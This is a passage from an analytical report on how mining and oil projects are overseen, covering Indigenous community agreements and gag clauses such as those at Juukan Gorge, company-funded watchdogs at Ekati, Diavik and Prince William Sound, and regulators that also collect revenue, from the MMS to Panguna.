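| 1 | The company promises the community that it will obey environmental law | The community may be able to enforce the law through the contract |
| 2 | The company will consult affected people | A chance to speak |
| 3 | A right to information and independent expert advice | Power to know |
| 4 | The community may suggest better systems, and the company must address the suggestions | Power to object and get an answer |
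| 5 | Joint decisions on some or all environmental issues | Shared power to compel |
| 6 | The community can act alone within set limits | Power to compel or stop |

The scale is especially useful for studying substitution because it includes a minus score, which marks agreements that may leave a community worse off than if it had never signed. A score of zero means the community has lost nothing. O'Faircheallaigh warns against applying the scale mechanically, because a community may reasonably accept weak environmental terms to get something it values more.

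By 2004 he had information on 73 Australian projects, 66 of them mines, with full copies of 46 agreements and extracts from eight more. The agreements dated from 1978 to 2003. He couldn't be certain what share of all agreements he had, but believed he had nearly all of them in several major mining regions. Because of confidentiality, he could describe only overall patterns.

Some agreements gave communities substantial money and new ways to limit damage, while others restricted rights the community already had and gave almost nothing in return. O'Faircheallaigh and Corbett (2005), in *Indigenous Participation in Environmental Management of Mining Projects*, concluded that most of the agreements they examined did not increase Aboriginal participation in environmental management. In an interview that KI First Nation (2008) reposted, O'Faircheallaigh said that about a quarter of the agreements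 he had studied were delivering very substantial benefits and about half were delivering little. He thought perhaps a quarter should not have been signed at all, including one that paid less than $100,000 over the whole life of a substantial project. He had examined 45 contracts in detail, according to *Land-use contracts fail to deliver for Aborigines* (Laurie, 2007).

These judgments rest mostly on what the contracts contained. Researchers knew much less about whether companies kept their promises or what effect the promises had. When O'Faircheallaigh wrote in 2004, almost all the evidence on final effects came from two uranium mines in the Northern Territory, where many promised benefits never arrived.

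O'Faircheallaigh found that agreements that paid well also tended to involve Indigenous people in environmental management and to protect their heritage beyond what the law required, while agreements that paid badly tended to be weak on everything. The size of the mine didn't explain the difference, since some small mines paid among the highest shares of their output. This result contradicts the simple idea that communities trade oversight for money. If they did, the agreements with the largest payments would tend to have the weakest environmental terms.

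Communities may still trade money for oversight within a single negotiation. A well-organized community might choose between a 3 percent royalty with joint decisions and a 4 percent royalty without them, while a weak one can get little or nothing of either. Comparing the two would show money and oversight rising together, even if each community gave up some of one to get more of the other. The finding does rule out the assumption that a community with little oversight must have been well paid for giving it up.

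### Why some communities get better terms

Under Australia's Native Title Act, groups that hold legally recognized traditional rights in land, or have a registered claim to them, can negotiate over mining but cannot veto it. If the parties haven't agreed within the negotiation period, initially six months, either can go to arbitration, where the arbitrator may not award payments based on profit or production. Arbitration therefore ends the community's chance of a royalty but only delays the company. As of 2004 the National Native Title Tribunal had never ruled that a project could not go ahead. So in many cases only the community had to settle, and agreements made under this law were generally worse for communities than those made under the Northern Territory's land rights legislation.

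The law explains only part of the difference between agreements, because agreements made under the same law also differed greatly, and some companies with no legal duty to negotiate signed better ones. The rest depends largely on political mobilization, which O'Faircheallaigh stresses in *Explaining outcomes from negotiated agreements in Australia and Canada* (2021). In Australia, agreements with substantial benefits most often came about when a regional body, such as an Aboriginal land council, supported the local group in negotiations. A land council can use what a company conceded in one negotiation as a precedent in the next. The Cape York Land Council built up its agreements this way between 1992 and 2001.

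Law and mobilization probably work together to give communities bargaining power. The law determines how much a company stands to lose without an agreement, and an organized community can increase that loss through publicity, lawsuits and alliances. Non-opposition clauses therefore do the most damage after signing, because they prohibit the activities that gave the community that power. A community that needs to renegotiate in year ten may have to do so without being able to use them.

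Companies can also choose to make negotiations fairer. O'Faircheallaigh (2015) gives the example of Rio Tinto, one of the world's largest mining companies. From the mid-1990s, its policy was to negotiate with every Indigenous community next to its mines, whether or not the law required it to. It generally funded the community's side, under rules that made the community's advisers answerable only to the community.

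### Juukan Gorge

On May 24, 2020, Rio Tinto blasted an area of Western Australia's Pilbara region that contained rock shelters with evidence of human occupation going back 46,000 years. The blast destroyed Juukan 2, the most important shelter. The company wanted iron ore that The New Daily (2020) valued at $135 million. The Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people (PKKP), the land's traditional owners, had a participation agreement with the company.

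Rio Tinto knew what the shelters contained. According to *Never Again* (2020), the interim report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia, the company had paid for studies that recovered some 7,000 artifacts, including a 4,000-year-old belt of human hair that linked the site to the ancestors of today's PKKP. The company also had mining options that would have spared the shelters, but it presented the PKKP with only one option, which involved destroying them. The PKKP therefore lacked the information they most needed, that the destruction was avoidable.

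The state had authorized the damage under section 18 of its Aboriginal Heritage Act 1972. The PKKP told the inquiry that their agreement prevented them from objecting to Rio Tinto's section 18 application or seeking an emergency order under federal heritage law (The Conversation, *Juukan Gorge inquiry puts Rio Tinto on notice*). Carol Meredith, chief executive of the PKKP's corporation, testified that before asking the federal government to intervene, the PKKP had to get Rio Tinto's permission, give 30 days' notice and hand over every document they planned to use. With the blast imminent, she said, "it was not in fact an option" (Common Dreams, *Australian Aboriginal leaders testify mining firms gag clause silencing opposition*, 2020). She also testified that Rio Tinto kept loading explosives during the talks, after promising to delay the blast.

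The PKKP could not appeal to the public either, as Rio Tinto's lawyers reminded them. "We were hamstrung, and we were reminded not to speak about this publicly," Meredith said (Ingram, 2020, *PKKP warned about gag clauses before Juukan Gorge blasts*).

It is hard to say how much difference the contract made. The committee concluded that Rio Tinto, the state and federal governments, native title law and the PKKP's own lawyers had all failed the PKKP. It called the federal heritage protection act "virtually moribund", so an emergency application might have failed even if the PKKP had been free to make one. The ban on speaking publicly probably mattered more. After the blast, Rio Tinto faced worldwide outrage and, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Juukan Gorge inquiry calls for overhaul* (2021), demands for action from its largest shareholders. If those shareholders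 had heard about the threat a week earlier, they might have been able to save the shelters.

Other groups in the Pilbara described similar agreements. The chair of the Banjima people's corporation said communities negotiating the early contracts "had no real choice" but to take what companies offered or get nothing (*Australian Aborigines face off with miners BHP and Rio Tinto*, BusinessLIVE, 2020). But BHP, Rio Tinto, Fortescue and others told the inquiry that the federal government should not get more involved and that negotiated agreements should remain the basis for managing heritage (Allam and Wahlquist, *Mining industry opposes new laws for Aboriginal heritage sites*, 2020).

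The committee disagreed. In December 2020 it recommended that Rio Tinto negotiate restitution with the PKKP, pay to reconstruct the shelters and remove gag clauses from its agreements. It said all mining companies in Western Australia should also remove their gag clauses and confirm publicly that they would not rely on them. It asked both governments to prohibit agreements that stop traditional owners from using heritage laws. It also said consent requires continuous review, so a signature from years earlier isn't enough.

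The final report, the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia's *A Way Forward* (2021), criticized Rio Tinto for failing to pass on new information relevant to the section 18 consent. It called for a national heritage law based on free, prior and informed consent that would include a ban on gag clauses. It also recommended reviewing the Native Title Act to address unequal bargaining positions. The House of Representatives' summary, also titled *A Way Forward*, stresses that Juukan Gorge "is not unique".

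Rio Tinto committed to modernizing its agreements, and Mining Monthly's *Rio reaches out* reported that a company executive had written to 12 Aboriginal groups about doing so. By the time of the interim report, the company and the PKKP had discussed restoring the gorge. The PKKP wanted a "keeping place", under their own control, for the artifacts. A company's promise not to enforce a gag clause is welcome, but the community still depends on the company's goodwill until the parties delete the clause or a law voids it.

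### When a contract is the only enforceable right

Defenders of agreements reasonably reply that a community cannot give up a veto it never had, and that where the law lets the mine proceed anyway, refusing to sign may leave the community with the damage and no money. In a monograph published by Australia's mining industry association, the anthropologist Marcia Langton (2023) argues that agreements can also deal with matters not envisaged in the Native Title Act, such as creating wealth and sustaining development after the mine closes.

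Contracts also last longer than corporate promises. O'Faircheallaigh points out that a new chief executive can cancel a voluntary program but not a contract, and a well-drafted agreement prohibits the company from selling the mine unless the buyer accepts the same duties. Some agreements even let a community go to court to enforce environmental laws that regulators are neglecting. That is valuable where governments are cutting back, as in Queensland, which eliminated 1,400 jobs in departments that dealt with environmental regulation, including those of 30 inspectors who checked on resource projects.

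Prno (2010), in *Impact and Benefit Agreements*, found that IBAs in northern Canada were generally meeting their objectives, especially in delivering benefits, though perceptions varied between communities. This supports the claim that communities often receive what companies promise, but an IBA can meet all its objectives without giving the community any power over the mine.

The reply is convincing only if the rights a community signs away are worth less than those it gains, and a community without a veto can still have valuable rights. Suppose a lawsuit would certainly fail but would delay construction by four weeks. Mining executives estimated that delays to large projects cost $20 million a week, so the company would lose $80 million. If the community promises not to sue in return for $1 million a year for twenty years, the company pays $20 million to avoid that loss. The community may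 still be right to accept, especially if it needs the money.

A community can get a contract without accepting silence. O'Faircheallaigh's comparison of Australia and Canada found that some agreements significantly restrict Indigenous people's use of their legal rights, while others contain no such restrictions. A company that wants cooperation, local workers and fewer disputes has reasons to sign without a gag clause. The case for a contract is therefore strongest where it gives the community information and an affordable way to compel the company to act, while leaving existing rights intact. The case is much weaker for a contract like the PKKP's, which restricted the community's access to the authorities when it most needed them.

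A contract with a community is also a poor reason to deny it a veto. South Australia's State Aboriginal Heritage Committee (2025) noted that, under a proposal to let native title groups withhold consent, a company could still ask the tribunal to overturn their decision. O'Faircheallaigh wants governments to require companies to negotiate agreements and to fund the communities' side. He does not offer agreements as an alternative to regulation.

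Governments may reduce their support once a company starts paying. O'Faircheallaigh found that some public agencies cut their ordinary funding to communities with agreements, and Levitan and Cameron describe companies taking over services that governments once provided. One Indigenous negotiator, who was satisfied with the IBAs he had worked on, still called them "a quick fix". He expected problems when the mines close and communities have neither the company's money nor the government services it had replaced.

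## Deals that pay for independent monitors

Some agreements require a company to fund scrutiny of itself. The companies behind the Ekati and Diavik diamond mines in Canada's Northwest Territories signed confidential IBAs with Indigenous groups, but they also signed public environmental agreements that required them to fund watchdogs.

### The Ekati agreement

The mining company BHP signed the Ekati agreement with the federal and territorial governments in January 1997, after a federal panel reviewed the mine and recommended approving it with conditions. The agreement created the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency, a nonprofit that monitors both the mine and its regulators. The agency's *Consolidated Environmental Agreement for the Ekati Diamond Project* (2019) sets out the terms, including amendments up to 2018.

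The agency has seven directors. Indigenous groups appoint four, and the company and the two governments jointly choose the other three, who cannot be employees of the company or either government. Directors do not represent the parties that appointed them.

For the first two years the agency's budget was 450,000 Canadian dollars a year, of which the company paid $350,000 and a government paid the rest. After that the company had to pay the whole core budget. The agency drafts a work plan and negotiates a matching budget with the company. If they can't agree, they consult the governments, and if that fails the dispute can go to three arbitrators, who hold public hearings and make a binding decision. A budget normally lasts two years, so the company can't respond to an unwelcome report by cutting the next month's payment. If the company stops paying, the minister can give 30 days' notice and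 take the money from its security deposit.

The company must send the agency its monitoring data on a schedule and in formats they agree on. It must also publish an annual report and, every three years, a longer one comparing the mine's effects with the predictions it made before the mine opened. The governments must also give the agency information. But the agency mostly reviews the company's own measurements, with help from outside experts, so it would struggle to notice a problem the company hasn't measured.

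The company and the governments may reject the agency's recommendations, but they must consider them seriously and give written reasons for any rejection. If the agency thinks a company report is inadequate, it can tell the territorial environment minister. If the minister agrees, the company has 60 days to correct the report. This arrangement would score about 4 out of 6 on O'Faircheallaigh's scale, because the company must respond to suggestions but does not share decision-making power.

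The company had to deposit about $11 million over ten years and provide a further $20 million guarantee to back the cleanup. The mine's water licence required much more. In 2020 the licence accounted for $273.9 million of the security and the environmental agreement for $20.0 million, according to the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency's *2020 IEMA AGM Annual Report Presentation* (2021).

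The agreement did not require anyone to promise silence in return, and it expressly preserves Aboriginal and treaty rights. But the impact and benefit agreements (IBAs) signed alongside it may restrict what the Indigenous groups can say. Because the agency's directors act as individuals, they may be able to raise concerns that a group has agreed not to raise.

### What the agency has changed

In July 2025 the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency found the summary in the company's 2024 annual report unsatisfactory. Its *Comments on the 2024 Environmental Agreement Annual Report, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2025) objected that the summary omitted incinerator test results and cases in which the mine had exceeded its water licence limits, and gave too little detail on elevated mercury and selenium in fish.

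In August the minister identified deficiencies in the report, and the company issued a revised version, Burgundy Diamond Mines' *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The agency was not solely responsible for this, since two government departments and the Tłı̨chǫ Government, an Indigenous government, had also reviewed the first version. But the process set out in the agreement worked as intended. If the minister had disagreed, the agency could have published its complaint but not made the company correct anything.

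The correction doesn't seem to have made the company much more careful. In May 2026 the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency's *Environmental Impact Report 2025, Comments, Ekati Diamond Mine* (2026) found the next three-yearly report unsatisfactory too, with significant gaps in the results on air, water, fish health and caribou. By then the company was in serious financial trouble, which may explain some of the gaps.

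The governments once proposed cutting the Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency's board from seven directors to six, and the agency objected. The amended agreement still provides for seven.

The Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency has had less success where the company could decline. In its 2023–2024 annual report, the agency again asked the company to integrate its separate sets of wildlife data, a request it had made "many times in the past".

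Northern Environmental Research & Development Service's *IEMA External Review* (2021) drew on 17 people who had worked with the agency, none of whom rated it negatively in any area. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agency commissioned the review and one of the 17 was its own executive director. The review's more informative finding is that checking whether anyone acted on the agency's recommendations was still a problem, although an earlier review had urged the agency to do this in 2009. Without such checks, it is hard to say how often the agency's advice has changed what happens at the mine.

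The reviewers also found that the public knew little about the agency. They suggested that people may not pay attention because they trust the watchdogs, and one interviewee said that "most people would rather go fishing". That may be true, but residents who had never heard of a problem would also pay little attention.

### Diavik, and what happens when a mine closes

Five Indigenous groups, the company and the governments signed the environmental agreement for the Diavik mine in March 2000. The agreement created the Environmental Monitoring Advisory Board, which the company funds and which monitors the mine and its regulators. Representatives of the five groups make up the board, according to a legislator's account in the NWT Hansard, the record of the territorial legislature. Some of the groups have very limited capacity to make submissions to regulators on their own, so the board gives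 them expertise they would otherwise lack.

The board's data are open to anyone. The Tłı̨chǫ Government's *EMAB launches new website* (2017) describes an online registry of the company's monitoring reports and the board's technical reviews and minutes. The mine's water licence covers security for the cleanup, and a draft licence from Diavik Diamond Mines (2020) includes a schedule on it.

Diavik's agreement lets the minister wind up the board once commercial production stops. In January 2026, two months before production ended, the company asked environment minister Jay Macdonald to wind it up. The company argued that the territory's regulatory system had matured since 2000 and that the board now duplicated it. The board replied that closing a mine calls for continued oversight. Cabin Radio's *NWT minister decides to shutdown Diavik watchdog by early 2027* reports that on July 31 Macdonald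 sided with the company and told the board to finish its work by the end of March 2027.

The Tłı̨chǫ Government and the Yellowknives Dene First Nation supported closing the board, while the North Slave Métis Alliance and the Kitikmeot Inuit Association wanted to keep it. In its place, the company will pay $150,000 a year for three years for independent technical reviews, then evaluate the fund with the Indigenous groups. Monitoring of the site could last into the 2040s, so most of that period has no guaranteed money for outside review.

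Macdonald's argument is reasonable in principle, because a second reviewer adds less when the first is competent. But he was judging the competence of his own government's regulatory system, which the board existed partly to watch.

Ekati's agreement contains no such clause. It requires the agency to exist until reclamation is complete, and it prevents the company from transferring its duties unless the buyer takes on all of them. These terms kept the agency going as the mine passed from BHP to Dominion Diamond and later to a subsidiary of Burgundy Diamond Mines.

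They did not prepare it for a mine that nobody wanted to buy. A court granted Burgundy protection from its creditors in May 2026, and in July a receiver took over to wind down the mine (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Receiver appointed to oversee winding down of Ekati diamond mine in N.W.T*). The territorial government became responsible for the cleanup. The $326 million that earlier owners had set aside as security now pays for both the cleanup and the agency (Niemuth, 2026, *Gov't consultations underway on shutdown of N.W.T.'s Ekati diamond mine watchdog*).

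In late September the two governments wrote to Indigenous groups to ask whether to terminate the agreement and dissolve the agency so that the money could go to remediation (Blake 2026, *NWT and Ottawa consider shutting down Ekati watchdog*). In October a Yellowknife legislator called for the funding to continue, and the minister answered that the government had to make hard choices (Blake 2026, *Minister says ‘tough decisions’ must be made over Ekati funds*). The governments had not announced a decision by the agency's annual meeting on November 13.

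Closing the agency would save fairly little. Even at $900,000 a year, twice its original budget, it would use less than 0.3 percent of the $326 million each year, or about 5.5 percent ($18 million) over twenty years. Officials have also said they are confident that the security will cover the full cost of the cleanup, which makes it harder to argue that they need the agency's share.

The case for keeping the agency is stronger now than when the mine was running. Ekati has ten open pits, six piles of waste rock and no final closure plan. *Ekati watchdog holds annual meeting amid uncertainty* (Blake, 2026) also cites executive director Marc Casas as saying that the territorial government, now in charge of the cleanup, will no longer give technical advice through the territory's usual review system. The agency would therefore be monitoring a government that is under pressure to keep costs down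 and is helping to decide whether the agency continues.

### The citizens' council in Prince William Sound

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission, which the state set up to investigate, found that the industry and its regulators had grown complacent after tankers carried oil through the Sound for twelve years without a catastrophe. Congress reached a similar conclusion, according to the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council's *About the Council*.

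Complacency is hard to correct because an unsafe system, like a safe one, can usually go years without a major accident. If, for example, the chance of a major spill is 1 in 500 each year with good precautions and 1 in 50 without them, the chance of going twelve years without a spill is about 98 percent with the precautions and 78 percent without. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the precautions are adequate, but it can make inspectors and escort ships look like a waste of money. People who fish in the Sound have more reason to keep asking whether the precautions are adequate, since a spill could take away their livelihoods.

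Citizens and the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and the tanker terminal at Valdez, jointly set up an advisory committee (Regional Citizens Advisory Committee, 1990). The committee, which became the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council, signed a contract with Alyeska in February 1990. The contract lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline and guarantees the council annual funding, access to Alyeska's facilities and "absolute independence", according to the council's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*.

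The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed later that year, required Alyeska to establish and fund a citizens' group. Alaska senator Frank Murkowski had proposed the amendment, according to the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council's *Stories of a Citizens Council* (2023). According to the council, the law and the contract give it similar powers because many of the people who helped set it up had also promoted citizen involvement in the law. The company's voluntary concession gave Congress a model to copy, although such concessions can also reduce the pressure for regulation.

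Cities such as Homer and Seldovia and groups such as Cordova District Fishermen United have seats on the board. The council reviews spill prevention plans and comments on how Alyeska and the tankers operate, but its role is only advisory. According to PolicyRisk's *Terminal and tanker oversight and monitoring*, a summary of the statute, the citizens' programs cannot sue anyone except to enforce contracts. That exception covers the council's own funding contract. The council's application to the Coast Guard for recertification under the Act includes its budget, latest audit and contract with Alyeska.

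Unlike the Ekati agency, which relies mainly on the company's measurements, the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council collects its own. According to its *Long Range Planning*, it has tested mussels and sediment for oil pollution since 1993, on a budget of $150,460 in fiscal year 2025. This testing gives the council some chance of finding errors in Alyeska's results.

The council has been willing to oppose the companies behind its funding. When Exxon, then a part owner of the pipeline, asked the Supreme Court in 2008 to overturn the punitive damages it owed over the spill, the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (2008) and its counterpart in Cook Inlet filed a brief supporting the people Exxon had harmed. More recently, the Prince William Sound council published an assessment of the risks and safety culture at Alyeska's Valdez terminal.

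The council's effect on safety in the Sound is harder to measure, because the same law that recognized it also required tankers to have double hulls, and the spill had changed what the public would tolerate. There is no similar port that had the new rules without the council to use for comparison.

### Conditions for independence

| | Ekati agency | Diavik board | Prince William Sound council |
|---|---|---|---|
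| Who appoints members? | Indigenous groups choose four; company and governments jointly choose three | Indigenous groups | Local cities, fishing groups and other organizations |
| Who sets the budget? | Agency and company negotiate; arbitrators can settle disputes | Company pays under the environmental agreement | Contract with Alyeska guarantees annual funding |
| What information does it get? | Company data on an agreed schedule | Company monitoring reports, which it publishes | Access to facilities, plus its own samples |
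| What power does it have? | Advice; company must give written reasons for refusing | Advice | Advice; it can sue to enforce its contract |
| What backs the cleanup? | $326 million in security | Security under the water licence | The spiller's legal liability and a federal fund, with no deposit |
| When does it end? | After full reclamation, though governments may end it sooner | By March 2027, at the minister's decision | When oil stops flowing |

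Company funding has not stopped these bodies from opposing company interests. The Ekati agency rejected reports by the company that paid for it, and the Alaskan council opposed one of its funder's owners in court. These favorable examples are easier to find than unfavorable ones, because a monitor that kept quiet to protect its budget would leave little evidence of it.

The company pays for these monitors but doesn't control who works there or how much money they get, which seems to protect them. At Ekati, the company could not fill a seat on its own, and it risked public arbitration if it wanted a smaller budget than the monitoring agency did.

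A monitor funded by annual payments can still lose its funding if the company fails. Ekati's agreement let the minister use the security deposit if the company stopped funding the agency, but it did not reserve any of that money for the agency, so the agency had to compete for it with the cleanup it was supposed to check. A separate trust could have avoided this. About $13.4 million set aside at the start of closure would fund the agency at $900,000 a year for twenty years, if the money earned 3 percent a year above inflation. The governments could not then free up money for the cleanup by dissolving the agency.

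The funding should also last as long as the danger does. Waste rock can pollute a lake long after mining ends, but the funding for Diavik's board was secure only while the mine kept producing. The Alaskan contract has a similar gap, since it ends when the oil stops flowing.

It also matters who can end the arrangement. The Indigenous groups appoint most of the Ekati agency's directors, but they are not parties to the agreement that created it. To change the terms that protect the agency, the governments and the company need either the unanimous approval of its directors or public meetings and consultation with the Indigenous groups. Consultation may delay a change or persuade the parties to drop it, but it doesn't give the groups a veto. In Alaska, federal law as well as its contract requires Alyeska to fund a citizens' council, so the council and the company could not end that duty by agreement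 alone.

The three bodies can find problems and make them public, but only a government can order a company to fix them. Part of a watchdog's value is that it can show when the regulator is failing to act, which Diavik's owner missed when it treated its watchdog as duplicating the regulator. The Ekati agency's 2025 complaint got results because the minister agreed with it, and a minister whose budget depended on the mine might have been slower to agree.

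## When the government that regulates also collects the money

Some governments depend heavily on a single mine or on their oil fields. They collect royalties and taxes, and sometimes own shares. Their officials also issue the permits and inspect the site.

### How the conflict works

Suppose an offshore oil field produces 100,000 barrels a day, which sell for $80 each, and the government takes a royalty of one eighth, or $1 million a day. An inspector wants the operator to stop for ten days to test a safety valve, which would delay $10 million of public income. Someone will eventually sell the oil, but a later government may collect the money, while the current one has to fill the gap in its budget.

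Profit taxes and government shareholdings make the conflict worse because, like a community's profit share, they bring in less when safety costs rise. Suppose the regulator orders a company to install $100 million of safety equipment. If the government taxes profits at 30 percent and the company can deduct the cost, it loses $30 million in tax revenue. If the government also owns 19 percent of the company, it bears 19 percent of the remaining $70 million, or about $13 million, which brings its total cost to about $43 million.

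It is reasonable to count the lost revenue, since someone has to weigh safety against its cost. An owner also has a reason to prevent accidents, because a wrecked rig earns nothing. But the lost revenue is immediate and easy to calculate, while the value of preventing an accident is not. Much of the damage from an accident would also fall on people who fish nearby and others whose losses don't appear in the government's accounts. An official responsible for both revenue and safety can settle the trade-off privately, whereas separate agencies have to argue about it, and outsiders may hear the argument.

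### The Minerals Management Service

From 1982 to 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties and enforced offshore safety rules. E&E News (2008) estimated that the agency collected about $10 billion a year in royalties.

The government had combined leasing, revenue collection and safety in one agency for a good reason. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* explains that the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had previously collected the royalties and treated the work as secondary. An independent panel reported in 1982 that this was costing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year, partly because companies were removing oil without declaring it. Few people worried about combining the three jobs, and most critics wanted the government to consolidate further.

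In September 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general, Earl Devaney, reported on the department's royalty-in-kind program, in which companies paid their royalties in oil or gas instead of cash. Nearly a third of the program's staff had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies they did official business with. In *Testimony of Earl E. Devaney*, Devaney (2008) told Congress that the most serious problem was "a pervasive culture of exclusivity", in which employees thought the usual federal rules didn't apply to them. The program had an unusual reporting structure in which managers supervised from a distance, and this helped the misconduct go undetected.

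Devaney also stressed that most of the program's employees had not taken part and that the findings did not implicate the whole agency. The scandal involved staff who handled royalties rather than rig inspections. Staff who accept a company's gifts might let it underpay the public, but that is a different problem from a regulator neglecting safety to protect public revenue. Even so, when President Obama announced in May 2010 that the agency would be broken up, he presented this as a further step after the cleanup of that corruption.

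### What the commission said about Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 men in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's Macondo well, which the rig had been drilling, then released more than four million barrels of oil. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which published its conclusions in *Deep Water* in January 2011.

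The commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions that had increased the risk. All nine had a less risky alternative, and at least seven of the decisions saved time. The MMS appears in the list only once, for approving BP's plan to set a cement plug unusually deep in the well.

The commission also criticized the government, writing that "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). A 1978 law required the government to develop offshore resources quickly, while the agency also had to protect workers and the environment. According to the commission, political demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits often pushed the agency toward development. An unclear mission and a shortage of technical experts, among other weaknesses, made this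 worse. The agency's offshore budget had also shrunk or stayed flat for twenty years while deepwater production boomed.

The commission therefore treated the demand for revenue as one of several pressures that weakened regulation. It did not conclude that this demand caused the blowout, or estimate how much of the agency's weakness came from lobbying rather than the demand for revenue. Its most specific examples concern lobbying. The agency tried under several administrations to require companies to adopt documented safety management systems, but the industry opposed this and the agency did not impose the requirement until September 2010. The agency also proposed collecting more data on accidents, but dropped the plan after the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost.

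As a result, companies had no legal duty to report near misses. The United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reporting of injuries, which suggested to the commission that many injuries went unreported. Regardless of its incentives, the regulator lacked information it needed to spot danger.

Carrigan doubts that the revenue role mattered much. The agency's royalty staff were mostly tax and business professionals in Colorado, while its offshore engineers and inspectors were mostly in Louisiana. The two groups shared information so poorly that the royalty staff had trouble getting production data. They therefore seem unlikely to have persuaded the offshore division to neglect safety.

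Carrigan argues instead that politicians and the public had come to favor drilling. Agency staff testified at 22 congressional hearings on offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one in the next 14 years. In March 2010, Gallup found that Americans who prioritized economic growth over the environment outnumbered those with the opposite priority by 15 percentage points. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases to encourage drilling, which a government interested only in royalties would not have done. But companies also pay for the leases themselves, and record lease sales followed in 1997 and 1998.

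Carrigan's evidence makes it unlikely that royalty collectors directly influenced the inspectors. Pressure for revenue could still have reached the inspectors through Congress and the interior secretary, who had reason to care about both revenue and safety. But Congress and the secretary would also have wanted drilling for jobs and cheaper fuel, so a separate safety agency would have faced much of the same pressure.

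### The split and the merger

In May 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into three. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue would collect the money, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management would lease the seabed, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement would police safety.

The commission welcomed the plan but thought it left safety too exposed to pressure for production and revenue. It wanted Congress to give the safety agency its own statute and its director a fixed term of five or six years. It also wanted industry fees to fund the regulators, as they fund the Federal Communications Commission. Existing inspection fees covered only about 3 percent of the offshore agency's budget. But if fees rose and fell with the number of rigs, a regulator that stopped drilling would lose income. A fixed charge would avoid this, much as Ekati's owner had to pay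 for its watchdog even if it disliked the reports.

The split changed less than its supporters hoped. The revenue staff already worked separately, so Carrigan concludes that the reorganization mostly formalized that division. Leasing and safety staff had worked closely together and continued to. Their two new bureaus shared a New Orleans office and a computer system, and officials identified 49 ways the bureaus depended on each other. One official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems.

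A separate safety bureau can also fail for reasons unrelated to revenue. An official at the GAO, Congress's audit agency, described a "perpetual churn of restructuring" at the bureau. Congress had provided money specifically to hire environmental oversight staff, but the bureau had not filled the posts and its managers could not explain why.

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* kept the revenue office separate to avoid conflicts of interest. It defended the merger by saying that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed failures by companies, not the old agency's organization. This leaves out the commission's call for fundamental reform of the regulatory structure.

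The Interior Department kept existing safety rules in force. It expects the merger to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities and to improve safety by reducing duplication. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that critics, including Democrats and environmentalists, argue that the merger reverses important reforms. Two days before the merger, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reported that lawmakers had called for an investigation. Reversing the split may have little effect if Carrigan is right that the split itself changed little. But a single director now controls both leasing and safety, and could move staff or money from one to the other.

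### Panguna

The US government could have managed without offshore royalties, which at $10 billion were about 0.4 percent of federal revenue in 2008. Papua New Guinea depended far more on Panguna, a copper and gold mine on the island of Bougainville. Bougainville Copper Limited, which ran the mine from 1972 to 1989, was majority-owned by the Rio Tinto group, and the national government owned about 19 percent. Over 15 years the mine provided 45 percent of the country's exports and 17 percent of government revenue, according to the University of Melbourne Archives' *Bougainville Copper Limited*.

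The database LittleSis reproduces figures, apparently from the company, on who received the money. The national government received 1,088 million kina (the country's currency), or 62 percent of the net cash the mine generated, an average of 64 million a year over 17 years. The provincial government and the landowners together received 114 million kina, including later provisions, or about 6.5 percent. The mine discharged its waste into the Kawerong and Jaba rivers, damaging land and fisheries downstream.

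On September 1, 1975, just before Papua New Guinea became independent, leaders in Bougainville declared the island independent, partly over its share of the mine's revenue. In 1976 the national government agreed to create a provincial government and give it almost all the mine's royalties, while landowners kept their existing 5 percent. The national government kept its taxes and dividends. Many Bougainvilleans concluded that the national government responded only to confrontation.

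In November 1988, after protests, sit-ins and roadblocks, landowners used stolen dynamite to sabotage the mine. Mining stopped in May 1989, and by the end of the year the company had left. The war between rebels and government forces lasted until 1997. It killed 15,000 to 20,000 people, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

Most scholars agree that the war would not have happened without the mine, but they disagree about how the mine led to it. The Lowy Institute emphasizes anger over inequality and environmental damage. An inquiry by the Australian Parliament called the mine "a catalyst for the conflict rather than the direct cause", pointing to existing tensions. Regan (2018), a historian of the conflict, emphasizes a shared Bougainvillean identity that developed during the 20th century. But Regan also finds that people began to discuss secession widely in the late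 1960s, largely because Australia, then the colonial power, had allowed the mine. Colonial Syndrome's *The War* focuses on the government's response to the sabotage. The company encouraged the government to use force, and the government sent paramilitary police with a record of human rights abuses.

These explanations may all be partly right, because they explain different things. Pollution and the division of money help explain the landowners' anger, and identity helps explain why it became a campaign for independence. The police response helps explain how sabotage became a war. Dependence on revenue probably mattered most to that response, because a government that stood to lose 17 percent of its income had good reason to want the mine reopened quickly. But governments also fight secessionists where there is no mine, so revenue alone can't explain the use of force.

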